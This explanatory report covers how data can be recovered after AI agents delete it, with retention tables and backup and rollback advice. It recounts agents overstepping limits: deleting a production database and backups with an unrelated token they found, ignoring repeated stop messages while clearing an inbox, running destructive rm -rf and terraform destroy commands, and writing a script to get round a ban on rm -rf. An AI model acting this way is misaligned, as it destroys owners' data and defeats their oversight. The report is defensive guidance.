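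| OneDrive and SharePoint | 93 days across two recycle bins, then 14 days in backups | Users from the first bin, a site administrator from the second, Microsoft from backups | Single files, if only the backups are left | Users can empty the first bin, administrators both; Microsoft gives no rule for programs |
| Amazon S3 with versioning | No limit, unless a lifecycle rule sets one | Anyone with permission to delete the marker | Versions that a person, program or rule has erased | Yes, by naming the version |
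| GitHub repository | 90 days | The owner of the account or organisation | Team permissions; some repositories that have forks (linked copies) | GitHub describes no way to do so |

Restoring can bring back more than the owner wants. On Drive, an administrator can choose only a range of dates, not single files, and everything permanently deleted in that range comes back. The user then has to share the files again.

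An agent can also accidentally shorten Microsoft's 93-day retention period. SharePoint's second recycle bin holds up to twice the site's storage quota. When it is full, SharePoint erases the oldest items first, so a very large deletion can push out items that other people deleted earlier.

### Version histories and their limits

The trash doesn't help if the agent overwrites a file instead of deleting it. To recover the earlier contents, the owner needs a version history, in which the service keeps a separate copy at each save.

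Version histories are limited too. Google may delete a Drive version after 30 days or once there are 100 newer ones, according to its *Check activity & file versions*. By default, SharePoint keeps up to 500 versions of each file, with no expiry date. The Microsoft employee jeresmith (2026) notes in *SharePoint Automatic Version History Cleanup (Intelligent Versioning)* that Office's automatic saving can create dozens of versions in a single editing session.

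Suppose the owner asks the agent to raise the prices of 600 products in a spreadsheet. The agent saves the file after each row and uses the wrong percentage throughout. If each save counts as a version, the last correct price list could disappear from Drive after 100 rows and from SharePoint after about 500. S3 would keep all 600 versions, and the shop would pay to store each one in full. If the agent instead saved once after making all the changes, the correct list would be the second-newest version on Drive or SharePoint.

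Microsoft says that versions SharePoint removes this way don't go to the recycle bin. SharePoint also has an automatic setting that thins out older versions, on the assumption that they become less useful with age. According to Microsoft, this takes up 96% less space over six months than a fixed limit of 500 versions, and some versions always remain. But if nobody notices an agent's mistake for months, the version from just before it may be gone.

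On Drive, the owner can mark the current version "Keep forever" before the agent starts. On any service, the owner can download a copy to preserve it. The agent should not have an account that can change the version limits. On SharePoint, this rules out site owner accounts, because site owners can override the organisation's settings, according to Microsoft's *Overview of version history limits for document libraries and OneDrive*.

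### Deletions that skip the desktop trash

The file manager on a Mac or Windows computer moves deleted files to a trash folder. The shell command `rm` bypasses that folder and removes files directly. With the options `-rf`, it removes whole folders without asking for confirmation.

One wrong path can therefore do great damage. Claude Code once deleted most of what was on a user's Mac. According to Claude's diagnosis, quoted by the developer Willison (2025), the command was meant to remove three project folders but ended in `~/`, which stands for the user's entire home folder.

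In February 2026 the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, to organise his wife's desktop and gave it permission to delete temporary Office files. It deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos instead. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes the agent's explanation that its script had run `rm -rf` on what it took to be a separate, empty folder.

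The photos were not in the Mac's trash. Time Machine, Apple's backup program, and standard disk recovery also failed, according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*. Davidov then phoned Apple, whose staff pointed him to an iCloud Drive feature that keeps files for 30 days after they are removed from the service. While the restore was still running, he wrote that he was watching it load "tens of thousands of files". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* records that he later reported the files recovered.

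The recovery worked because iCloud kept its own copies of the files for 30 days, regardless of how the agent had deleted them on the Mac. Davidov still had to notice the loss within that time. A folder that existed only on that computer would not have had this protection.

### Deletions through an API

Agents often reach email and online files through an API, the set of requests that a service accepts from programs. Gmail's API has one request that moves a message to the trash and another that deletes it immediately. Google's reference page for the delete request states that it "cannot be undone" and recommends the trash instead.

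The owner of a Gmail account can prevent an agent from erasing email immediately by limiting the permissions they grant when connecting it. Google's `gmail.modify` permission lets a program read, write and send email, but not bypass the trash. Immediate erasure requires the full mail permission, which Google tells developers to request only if their program needs to erase email this way.

Drive has no such safeguard for files that the user owns. According to Google, a program with the general permission to manage a user's files can also erase them without using the trash. Erasing a folder also erases everything in it that the user owns, and a single request can empty the whole trash. In a shared drive, where files belong to the organisation, only an account with the organizer role can erase them. The shop could therefore keep its invoices in a shared drive and give the agent an account with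 a lower role.

In the same month as Davidov's incident, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an agent that ran on a Mac mini in her home. She told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), she said this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness shortens a long context, and the agent lost her instruction.

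The agent began clearing the inbox. Yue sent three messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer.

Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that the agent had deleted the entire inbox. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, puts the number of deleted emails in the "hundreds". Yue's screenshot is better evidence, and in it the agent says it will "trash EVERYTHING" from before 15 February that is not on its list of emails to keep.

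If the agent's tool did use Gmail's trash, Yue had 30 days to move the emails back herself. She doesn't say in her quoted posts whether she did. The trash would have protected her better than her instruction did, because it doesn't depend on what is in the agent's context.

### A loss that nobody notices until day 40

Suppose the agent uses the owner's account to empty a shared folder of supplier invoices on day 1, and the accountant asks for one of the invoices on day 40. Whether anyone can still restore that invoice depends on the service and on how the agent deleted the files. The table also includes a deleted GitHub repository for comparison.

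| What the agent did on day 1 | What is possible on day 40 |
|---|---|
| Moved the files to Drive's trash | An administrator can restore them until about day 56 |
| Erased them from Drive, or emptied the trash as well | Nothing; the administrator's 25 days ended around day 26 |
| Deleted them from SharePoint or OneDrive | A user can restore them until about day 94 |
| Also emptied the first recycle bin | A site administrator can restore them until about day 94 |
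| Also emptied the second bin, with an administrator's account | Nothing; Microsoft's backups ended around day 15 |
| Sent ordinary delete requests to a versioned S3 bucket | A developer can delete the markers, unless a lifecycle rule has erased the files |
| Erased every version in S3, or versioning was off | Nothing |
| Deleted a GitHub repository | The owner can restore it until about day 91 |

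Drive's administrator tool searches by the date files left the trash, which is around day 31 in the first row. An administrator who enters day 1, when the agent did the damage, will not find the files. The activity log may also cause confusion, because it lists "Google System" as the user who deleted the files when the 30 days ran out.

The administrator has about 16 days left, and the restored files may take several days to appear. Starting a second restore while the first is running will stop one of them. The owner also needs enough free storage, because the restore stops when it reaches the storage limit.

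Recovery is less certain without a company administrator. In a 2024 version of its help page, Google told owners of personal accounts that they might get erased files back within 25 days.

### When the law requires data to go

Keeping deleted items can conflict with a duty to erase them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, gives people the right in many circumstances to have a company erase their personal data without undue delay.

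Suppose a former customer asks the shop to delete her data. If the owner only moves her emails to Gmail's trash, an administrator can restore them for up to 55 days. A document about her in SharePoint could survive for 107 days, including the time in Microsoft's backups. If a photo she sent in is stored in a versioned S3 bucket, deleting it would only add a delete marker, and the photo would remain in the bucket indefinitely.

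The main compromise between keeping data recoverable and deleting it is a fixed time limit, after which nobody can recover it. Google (2020) introduced the 30-day limit for Drive's trash partly to make sure that items in the trash "are actually deleted as expected". Google also gives privacy as its reason for not keeping deleted Gmail data beyond the 25 days in which an administrator can restore it.

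The owner can erase data sooner by emptying the trash or using a permanent deletion request. AWS publishes sample code that erases every version of an object. These tools have legitimate uses, but they also make an agent's mistakes permanent. The shop can guard against those mistakes and still meet customers' erasure requests if it allows the agent only to move things to the trash and has a person handle the requests.

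On S3, the shop has to set the time limit itself. A lifecycle rule that erases old versions after 60 days would leave the invoices recoverable on day 40 and eventually remove the customer's photo. If 60 days is too long to keep the photo, the owner should erase it by hand.

Companies sometimes must preserve records for a court case or a tax inspection. Microsoft's retention settings override the limits on version history, whether the settings require SharePoint to keep a version or delete it. Google's archive tool, Vault, can hold files and emails beyond the 25 days in which an administrator can restore them. The retention rule must be in place before the data disappears, and staff can then export the data but not restore it directly to the user's account. For a shared drive, the limit for a direct restore remains 25 days even with a Vault rule, according to Google's *Delete or restore a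 shared drive and its files for your users*.

A rule that keeps all invoices for a year would have let the shop recover them on day 40, even if the agent had erased them. The same rule applied to all customer email would keep the messages that the former customer wanted erased, so the owner needs separate rules for invoices and email.

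## Can an agent destroy the backups as well?

A program with enough permission can delete backups, just as it can empty a trash folder. In April 2026 a coding agent sent a single request that deleted a company's live database and the backups stored alongside it.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. It kept its database with the hosting company Railway, on a volume, which is a disk that Railway attaches to a customer's program. The founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April, a Friday. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives the order of events:

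1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test version of the software, when it found that a credential didn't match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an API token, a key that lets a program send requests to a service, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
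4. It sent Railway one `volumeDelete` request, which named the volume only by an identifier.
5. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Like the Replit agent's account of its mistake, this is weak evidence of the cause.

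PocketOS's backups on Railway were deleted along with the volume. Railway's *Backups* page warns that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Another customer, tlonny, had already raised this concern in a Railway forum thread, *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, because they often wiped test volumes and feared wiping the live one by accident.

The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. He restored it, and on Saturday morning customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars whose reservations were missing from the database. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. His newest clients no longer had accounts in the database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them because the restore did not cover its records.

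### How much PocketOS lost in the end

When Crane published his account on Saturday 25 April, he believed that three months of reservations were gone. Some later records repeat this. For example, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, lists "significant data loss".

The data came back about two days after the deletion. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) quotes a post from that Sunday in which Crane said Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had "got our data restored within 30 minutes" of finding out. Cooper confirmed this to ABC News, and Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab also wrote that the customer had all its data again. Since both companies agree, probably little or no data was permanently lost, and the damage was mainly the outage and the weekend of manual work.

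It is less clear which copy Railway restored. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab describes backups that customers schedule and off-site "disaster backups" that Railway keeps for every customer, but he does not say which kind Railway used. He writes that the deletion made the scheduled backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, which suggests that they may still have existed.

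PocketOS could not have planned on either. Ten days earlier, a customer asked whether Railway had any deeper backup of an overwritten volume that had held three months of data (mihaelgirotto01-ai, 2026, *Volume accidentally overwritten*). Railway's support bot replied that there were no snapshots beyond the backups customers set up themselves. The bot may have been wrong, or Railway may not have offered its disaster backups for customers' own mistakes.

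### Who was responsible

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive actions, and his project had written safety rules, but neither stopped the agent. A Hacker News commenter quoted a post in which Crane said Cursor had been in Plan Mode. According to Crane, Cursor markets that mode as read-only until the user approves a plan.

He criticizes Railway's design because its API deleted a live volume without requiring confirmation, the backups were deleted along with the volume, and a token made for managing domains could delete databases. He calls every Railway token "effectively root", meaning it can do anything.

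Cooper stressed to ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had a token with full permissions. Abdelwahab adds that Railway offers narrower tokens, which work only in one workspace, project or environment. Crane's "effectively root" is therefore too strong, though none of the tokens Abdelwahab lists is limited to one kind of action, such as changing domains. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token page didn't make the choice of tokens obvious, and that deletions through the dashboard had a 48-hour delay but those through the API did not.

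Many commenters on Hacker News put most of the blame on PocketOS, which had left a powerful key where an agent could read it, had not checked how its backups worked and had no recent copy with another provider. Others replied that a person could have made the same mistake, and that no ordinary token should be able to delete a database and all its backups in one call.

These criticisms are compatible. Railway could have prevented the deletion, and it has since added the 48-hour delay to the API and to the deletion of backups. PocketOS could have avoided the three-month gap without help from its vendors by copying its database elsewhere every night. The written rules gave the least protection because nothing enforced them.

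Crane also wants services to ask for confirmation before any destructive action. Several commenters pointed out that an agent would just send the confirmation as a second request. The confirmation would have to go through something the agent cannot use, such as the owner's phone, which is one of Crane's suggestions.

### Which backups an agent can reach

A backup protects only against actors who cannot delete it. To apply this to an agent, the owner has to count every credential it could find as well as those it was meant to have. Let *C* be the set of all credentials the agent can obtain, including any it finds by using the others, and let *D*(*c*) be everything that credential *c* can delete. The agent can destroy

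the union of *D*(*c*) over all *c* in *C*,

and only a backup outside that union is safe from it. At PocketOS, permission to read files on a developer's machine led to a token, and the token led to every volume in the Railway account.

An agent can often reach local copies too. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes an agent that was cleaning up a test folder on Windows and followed links from it into the live files. It deleted 48,218 of them, along with the Git history that could have restored them. The story comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, but it shows why developers push their commits to another machine.

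Several copies under one account can also be lost together. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian fund with $124 billion in assets, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024). The deletion also applied to the copies in other regions, but the fund recovered from a backup it kept with another company.

### Separate accounts and credentials

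The shop can keep its backups in a separate account, ideally with another provider. The shop's server can send the copies there, using a credential that should let it add files but not delete them. Alternatively, the backup account can fetch the copies itself, which requires only permission to read the shop's database. The second arrangement is safer when an agent works on the server, because the server holds no key to the backups.

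Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* shows the first arrangement. A small program exports the database every night with `pg_dump` and uploads the file to a storage bucket. The guide explains that only an off-site export survives the deletion of a volume or project, so Railway's scheduled backups and point-in-time recovery cannot replace it.

However, the guide's example creates the bucket in the same project and stores its keys in the export program's settings. An agent with an account-wide token could probably find those keys and empty the bucket. Railway also mentions buckets outside its service, which are the better choice for this purpose.

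Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through Railway's own server for MCP, a common standard for linking agents to services. The server gives agents a fixed set of tools and keeps no tokens on disk. His claim that this makes it impossible for an agent "to go rogue" is a vendor's claim about its own product. The server would not have helped if the PocketOS agent had used it and still found the old token in a file.

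### Locks on files and vaults

Nobody can change or delete an immutable backup until its retention period ends. Amazon S3's Object Lock feature provides this protection by attaching an end date to a particular version of a file. Suppose the shop uploads `shop-1-december.dump` with a lock until 31 December. An ordinary delete request would still only hide the file behind a delete marker, but S3 would now reject a request to erase the locked version.

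The lock has two modes. In governance mode, an administrator with a special permission can shorten the period or delete the version early. This is useful for correcting mistakes, but an agent that obtains the administrator's credentials can do the same. In compliance mode, nobody, including the account owner, can delete the version or shorten its period. The only way to remove it sooner is to close the account.

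A vault lock applies the same idea to a collection of backups, so nobody has to set a date on each one. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes a storage service in which a backup's contents never change, but users with the right permission can delete the backup. An administrator can prevent this by setting a minimum retention period of 2 to 5,475 days (15 years) on the vault. The lock can cover daily, weekly, monthly or manual backups.

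Google Cloud points out that the automatic backup schedule has to fit the lock. A schedule that keeps only seven daily backups would conflict with a 30-day lock, because the service would have to delete backups that the lock still protects. Amazon's backup service also offers vault locks in both modes. In compliance mode, users have at least three days to remove the lock, after which nobody can.

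### Delayed deletion and offline copies

Delayed deletion applies soft deletion to whole volumes and backups. Simplified code that Abdelwahab published for Railway's volumes schedules the deletion to happen after a fixed delay.

The delay before deletion has to apply to every deletion method. Railway's dashboard had such a delay long before April 2026, according to a reply to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, but the API request the agent used bypassed it.

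A delay before permanent deletion also helps only if somebody notices in time. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of discovering the deletion, so 48 hours would have been ample. But the deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, and if PocketOS had been closed for the weekend, the 48 hours would have ended on Sunday afternoon, before anyone returned to work. An immediate alert to the owner's phone makes a short delay much more useful.

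An offline copy, such as a disk in a drawer, needs no software protection until somebody plugs it in, because no credential can reach it. A person has to update it, so it is often the oldest copy. Many administrators combine it with others under the "3-2-1" rule, which calls for three copies of the data, on two kinds of storage, with one in another place.

### The PocketOS deletion with each defence in place

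The table covers one defence at a time. For the locks, the assumption is that PocketOS made a copy every night and kept it in storage that the agent's token could reach, and that the agent tried to delete that copy.

| Defence | Where the deletion would have stopped | What PocketOS would have lost |
|---|---|---|
| Token limited to staging | At the first request, unless the volume also belonged to staging | Nothing |
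| Nightly copy in a separate account | After the live volume and its backups; the token would not work in the other account | Bookings since the last copy |
| Object lock in governance mode | Possibly nowhere, because a token with full permissions could include the right to override the lock | Possibly everything since the three-month-old copy |
| Object lock in compliance mode | At the locked copy | Bookings since the last copy |
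| Vault lock that nobody can remove | At the vault | Bookings since the last copy |
| 48-hour delay on the volume and its backups | Before anything was erased, if somebody cancelled in time | Nothing |
| Offline copy | At the disk in the drawer | Bookings since somebody last updated it |

Only the narrower token and the delay would have saved the live database. With the other defences, PocketOS would still have been out of service while it restored a copy. A small firm would get the most protection for its effort by delaying deletions and keeping a nightly copy in a separate account.

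### The limits of a locked backup

Locking a backup also preserves any mistakes in it. Daily copies don't help once they all date from after a mistake. Keeping a few monthly copies for a year would cover mistakes that take longer to find.

Locking existing backups also doesn't ensure that new ones arrive. An agent can stop new backups by changing the database password or deleting the nightly job, which leaves the old copies intact but increasingly out of date. The backup account should therefore alert the owner when an expected copy is missing.

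Storage is fairly cheap for a small database. Railway charges $0.015 per gigabyte per month for its buckets. At that price, keeping thirty daily exports of 20 GB each would cost $9 a month, and keeping a year of them would cost about $110 a month. But if someone accidentally puts a strict lock on a 2,000 GB copy for a year, the shop cannot delete it early and has to pay $360 to store it. The shop also cannot delete a customer's personal data from a locked copy early, so it should not lock copies for longer than it needs them.

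Restoring can also be slow. Downloading a 500 GB copy at 100 megabits per second takes about 11 hours, and the database then has to load it. At PocketOS, the restore took half an hour, but two days passed before Railway carried it out. Knowing whom to call and whether the provider promises a recovery time may matter more than connection speed.

Stolen administrator rights weaken most of these defences. If one person manages both the shop and the backup account from the same laptop, an agent on that laptop may find both sets of credentials. Even in compliance mode, an administrator can stop future backups or close the account. An administrator may also be able to delete the encryption key, which would make the locked copies unreadable. Amazon waits at least seven days before deleting such a key, which leaves some time to cancel. The owner should keep the backup account's credentials on a device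 that no agent uses.

### Testing whether a backup can be restored

Some backups fail when they are needed. In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* from 22 November to 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and the agent had erased the season.

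TV4 disputes the agent's role. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that TV4 first said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that this was not a case of an agent "acting independently". Around 15:00 that day, TV4 announced that its investigation had found that "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI, was the cause. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment.

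Press reports differ on how firm the denial was. *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* (Digital Trends) reports that Lindqvist did not entirely rule out AI. *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* (Observator News) quotes her calling the claim "not true" after TV4's own news desk had repeated it. TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private, according to *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware). The claim about the agent rests on anonymous sources in one newspaper and remains unconfirmed.

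TV4 confirmed that the edit was lost and that Mastiff's backup failed, so both are much better established. The raw footage survived, so the editors can rebuild the season, but they have to start from the beginning.

A restore drill can reveal such a failure before an accident does. Railway describes one for PostgreSQL, which the web shop could follow with small changes:

1. Create an empty database on a different server from the live one.
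2. Load the latest export into it with `pg_restore`, using the option that stops at the first error. Without that option, the command may continue and leave gaps.
3. Compare the number of rows in each table with the live database. Railway's sample query returns estimates, so it is worth counting the orders and discount codes exactly.
4. Look at a few recent orders to check that the export is as new as it should be.
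5. Write down how long the restore took and how old the export was. These are the shop's real recovery time and recovery point.

Railway's version uses a temporary database on the live server and deletes it at the end. A separate server is safer because a wrong name in the delete command cannot delete the live database. Using one also shows that the export works without anything from the original machine.

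The drill should include trying the provider's own restore button on a test project, because its effects can be surprising. Railway's guide says restoring an old backup removes all newer ones, but Railway's *Backups* page says the newer ones stay on the previous volume. Until a test shows which is right, the owner should export the current data before using the button.

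## How are a deployment and a cloud configuration rolled back?

In step 4 of its task, the agent put a new version of the shop on the live server. Going back to the previous version can take seconds, as long as the database still works with the old code. The shop also rents its server, network and database from a cloud provider. An old description of those resources is much less useful for a rollback than the old code, because the description contains none of the data stored in them.

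### Numbered releases

To make a deployment reversible, developers package each version of the software with the libraries it needs, give the package a number and never change it afterwards. If the agent deploys a faulty release 42, release 41 still exists unchanged, and the team can roll back by running it again without rebuilding it. This can fail if the team identifies releases by a movable label such as `latest`, because the label may already point to the faulty version.

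Some firms keep the old release running so they can return to it faster. In a blue-green deployment, one set of servers runs release 41 and another runs release 42. A load balancer, which distributes incoming requests, sends them all to the servers running release 42. To roll back, the owner points the load balancer at the servers running release 41.

A canary release limits the damage by sending only a small share of customers to the new version at first. Suppose the shop receives two orders a minute and one order in ten uses a discount code. If 5% of customers get release 42 for half an hour, it handles about 3 of the 60 orders. A fault in the discount codes would harm very few people, but the owner could easily miss it, because there is about a 74% chance that none of release 42's orders would use a code. The trial would have to last about five hours for release 42 to have a 95% chance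 of receiving at least one order with a code.

*A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver, 2026) calls both methods "approximate and reactive" because they reveal a problem only after it has happened. The usual measurements can also miss a problem. *ARBITER* (2026), which tests an agent that repairs online services, describes faulty releases that make some servers very slow. Those servers complete so few requests that nearly all completed requests are still fast, and the delay may appear only in the slowest 0.1%. The number of requests completed per second is a better warning sign.

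Software updates cause roughly 27% of unplanned outages, according to IBM Research's *Teams of agents can take the headaches*. An agent that responds to such an outage by adding servers just runs more copies of the faulty version, so *ARBITER* includes a test of whether the agent rolls the release back instead.

Going back to release 41 would restore the shop's file of discount codes, which is part of the release, but not the database rows the agent deleted or any settings stored outside the release, such as the key for the payment service.

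### Renaming a column without losing the way back

An unchanged release can fail when the database it depends on changes. If the agent renames the database column `expiry` to `valid_until` for release 42, as in the earlier example, going back to release 41 breaks the checkout. In a canary release, the checkout would break even before a rollback, because most customers would still be using release 41 when the column was renamed.

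Developers avoid this by adding the new column first and removing the old one last.

| Step | Releases that work afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1. Add an empty column, `valid_until` | 41 |
| 2. Deploy release 42, which reads `expiry` and writes to both columns | 41, 42 |
| 3. Copy the existing dates into `valid_until` | 41, 42 |
| 4. Deploy release 43, which reads `valid_until` and writes to both | 41, 42, 43 |
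| 5. Deploy release 44, which uses only `valid_until` | 43, 44 |
| 6. Remove `expiry` | 44 |

The copying comes after step 2 because release 41 writes only to `expiry`, so any code it added after the copying would have no date in the new column. For the same reason, an owner who goes back to release 41 has to repeat step 3 before moving forward again.

The danger after step 5 is less obvious. If the owner then returned to release 42, the shop would run without errors but read dates that release 44 had stopped updating, so it might reject valid codes. Step 6 destroys data, and only a database backup or branch can bring the old column back afterwards. It makes sense to let the agent carry out the first five steps and to wait a few weeks before the last.

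### Why yesterday's configuration creates an empty database

Many firms describe the servers, networks and databases they rent in text files, and a tool creates these resources from the files. This practice, called infrastructure as code, lets developers review and version the files like other software, as *SWE-InfraBench* (2026) explains. Terraform, a widely used tool from HashiCorp, is declarative, which means the files describe the desired result and Terraform works out the steps.

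Terraform also needs a state file, according to HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*. The file links each entry in the configuration to a real resource. If the configuration declares a database called `shop`, the state file holds the identifier that the cloud provider gave the real database.

A change normally goes through three stages:

1. Terraform looks up every resource in the state file and updates the file to match what it finds, as HashiCorp's *State* describes.
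2. `terraform plan` compares the configuration with the state file and lists the changes it would make.
3. `terraform apply` makes the changes, usually after a person has typed "yes".

Terraform creates resources that are declared in the configuration but missing from the state file after the first stage. It deletes those that appear only in the state file, and adjusts the settings of those that appear in both. A separate command, `terraform destroy`, deletes every resource listed in the state file.

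Suppose the agent removes the shop's database from the configuration and applies the change. The database is still in *S* but no longer in *C*, so Terraform deletes it. The owner then restores yesterday's configuration from Git and applies that. The database is now in *C* but not in *S*, so Terraform creates a new one with the right name, size and settings, but no orders. To get the orders back, the owner has to tell Terraform to build the database from a snapshot, if there is one.

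The state file can cause similar surprises:

- **If it is missing,** *S* is empty and Terraform plans to create everything again. The existing resources keep running, but Terraform no longer knows about them.
- **If it is outdated,** Terraform can't find resources that somebody created since, because it looks up only those in the file. It may create second copies of them.
- **If it belongs to another system,** `terraform destroy` deletes that system.

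By default, Terraform keeps the state file on the user's computer. HashiCorp recommends storing it online, where a team can share it and keep earlier versions.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion of February 2026

DataTalks.Club offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, published his own account of losing its database, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, and added details in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

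On the evening of 26 February, Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added it to the Terraform configuration that already managed his course platform. The agent advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it. He had also recently changed computers and assumed that his state file was online, but it was still on the old machine.

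| What the state file listed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Nothing | `terraform apply` began creating a second copy of the whole system, until Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it |
| Some of the new duplicates | The agent began deleting the duplicates individually with AWS commands, while Grigorev copied his old Terraform folder to the new computer |
| The live course platform | The agent had unpacked the old folder and replaced the current state file with the one inside it; it then ran `terraform destroy` |

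The agent announced the last command before running it, saying that removing the resources through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev agreed because he thought the state file still listed only the duplicates. The command deleted the course platform's servers, network, load balancers and database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

Fortune (2026) identifies a small setup mistake on a new laptop as the root cause. That mistake explains the duplicates, but Terraform could not have deleted the live database because of an empty state file alone. The deletion also required the old state file to arrive during the cleanup.

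According to the interview, Grigorev told the agent not to touch production, to delete only the new resources and to show him a list of what it would delete first. But he was running Claude Code in a mode that skips permission requests, and his timeline includes an "auto-approve" command, which skips Terraform's own confirmation prompt. The command `terraform plan -destroy` would have listed the course database without deleting anything.

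### How AWS recovered the data

Grigorev expected to restore the snapshot that AWS had made at 2:00 that morning. The event log showed that it had existed, but he could not open it. AWS had deleted the automated snapshots along with the database.

Around midnight, Grigorev paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. Support replied in about 40 minutes and found a snapshot that was not visible in his account. AWS made the snapshot available the following evening, about 24 hours after the deletion. He then used Terraform to build a new database from it. One table contained 1,943,200 rows. The platform went back online with the homework intact.

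AWS's documentation is inconsistent about whether such a recovery is possible. According to AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*, automated backups deleted with a database "can't be recovered". According to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, customers should contact support immediately, because recovery "might be possible for up to six days". Grigorev's experience supports the second page, but recovery isn't guaranteed, so a company should not rely on it.

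### What Grigorev changed

Grigorev moved the state file to Amazon S3 so it no longer depends on one laptop. He also began keeping backups that Terraform does not manage. Every night, an automatic job restores the latest backup to a new database and counts the rows in one table. It then stops the database and keeps it as a spare until the next night. The count shows that the backup can be restored and read, but it wouldn't reveal missing rows in other tables.

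Grigorev also took away the agent's permission to run commands or write files in his Terraform work. The agent may generate a plan, which he reads before running the commands himself. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that none of the preventive measures involved changes to the agent, but Grigorev's post describes this restriction.

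In the interview, he said he doesn't blame Claude, because he saw the command and let it run. He moved the new website to its own Terraform project but kept both in the same AWS account, because separate accounts seemed like too much work for one person. He accepts that a persistent agent could still reach the live database.

### Settings that make a deletion recoverable

Grigorev also turned on deletion protection in AWS and a similar setting in Terraform. These and two backup settings determine what is left after someone runs `terraform destroy` by mistake.

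| Setting | What happens to the database | What the owner has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `prevent_destroy` in Terraform | Terraform rejects the plan before deleting anything | The whole system, still running |
| Deletion protection in AWS | AWS rejects the request to delete it | The database, though Terraform may have deleted the servers |
| Final snapshot | AWS saves a copy, then deletes the database | All data up to the deletion, in a copy that does not expire |
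| Retained automated backups | AWS deletes the database and keeps the backups | Earlier states, until the retention period ends |
| None of these | AWS deletes the database and its automated backups | Any snapshots somebody made by hand, and possibly help from AWS support |

AWS advises customers to take a final snapshot when deleting a database, even if they retain its automated backups, because those backups eventually expire. But some databases, such as those that have failed, can be deleted only without a final snapshot.

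Deletion protection in Amazon RDS applies in the web console, on the command line and in the API, according to AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018). Railway's deletion delay, by contrast, did not cover API requests.

The AWS console turns on deletion protection for a new database by default. Terraform's default is to leave it off and have AWS delete the automated backups with the database, according to a copy of the documentation published by OpenFabr. A database an agent sets up through Terraform may therefore have less protection than one a person sets up in the console. Fluid Attacks' *Lack of protection against deletion* recommends setting `deletion_protection = true` and `skip_final_snapshot = false` in the configuration.

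Any person or agent with permission to change the database's settings can switch off deletion protection with one command. Similarly, `prevent_destroy` stops working if someone removes the whole database entry from the configuration. Grigorev mentions a post about a coding agent that was not allowed to run `rm -rf` and wrote a Python script to do the same thing. These settings protect well against a careless command, but to stop an agent that works around obstacles, the owner has to give it credentials that cannot modify or delete databases.

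### STRATUS: undoing repairs that make things worse

An agent repairing a live system uses many kinds of command, any of which could worsen the fault. The idea of undoing such commands automatically is older than language model agents. In *Automatic Undo for Cloud Management via AI Planning*, Weber, Wada and colleagues (2012) warned that a few wrong API calls could delete a production disk.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the University of Illinois, IBM and Tsinghua University that uses four agents. One agent detects a fault, one diagnoses it, one tries to repair it and one undoes failed repairs. The system works with Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines. Like Terraform, Kubernetes takes a description of the desired state and changes the running system to match it, so undoing a change often means declaring the earlier state again.

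STRATUS allows only actions it can undo. It rejects destructive actions or replaces them with recoverable ones, for example by moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. Only the repair and undo agents may change anything, and never at the same time. STRATUS also blocks commands that chain several operations, because it can check single commands more reliably.

To decide whether a repair has helped, STRATUS calculates the severity of the system's state *s*:

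*μ*(*s*) = *w*₁ · (active alerts) + *w*₂ · (broken service guarantees) + *w*₃ · (unhealthy machines),

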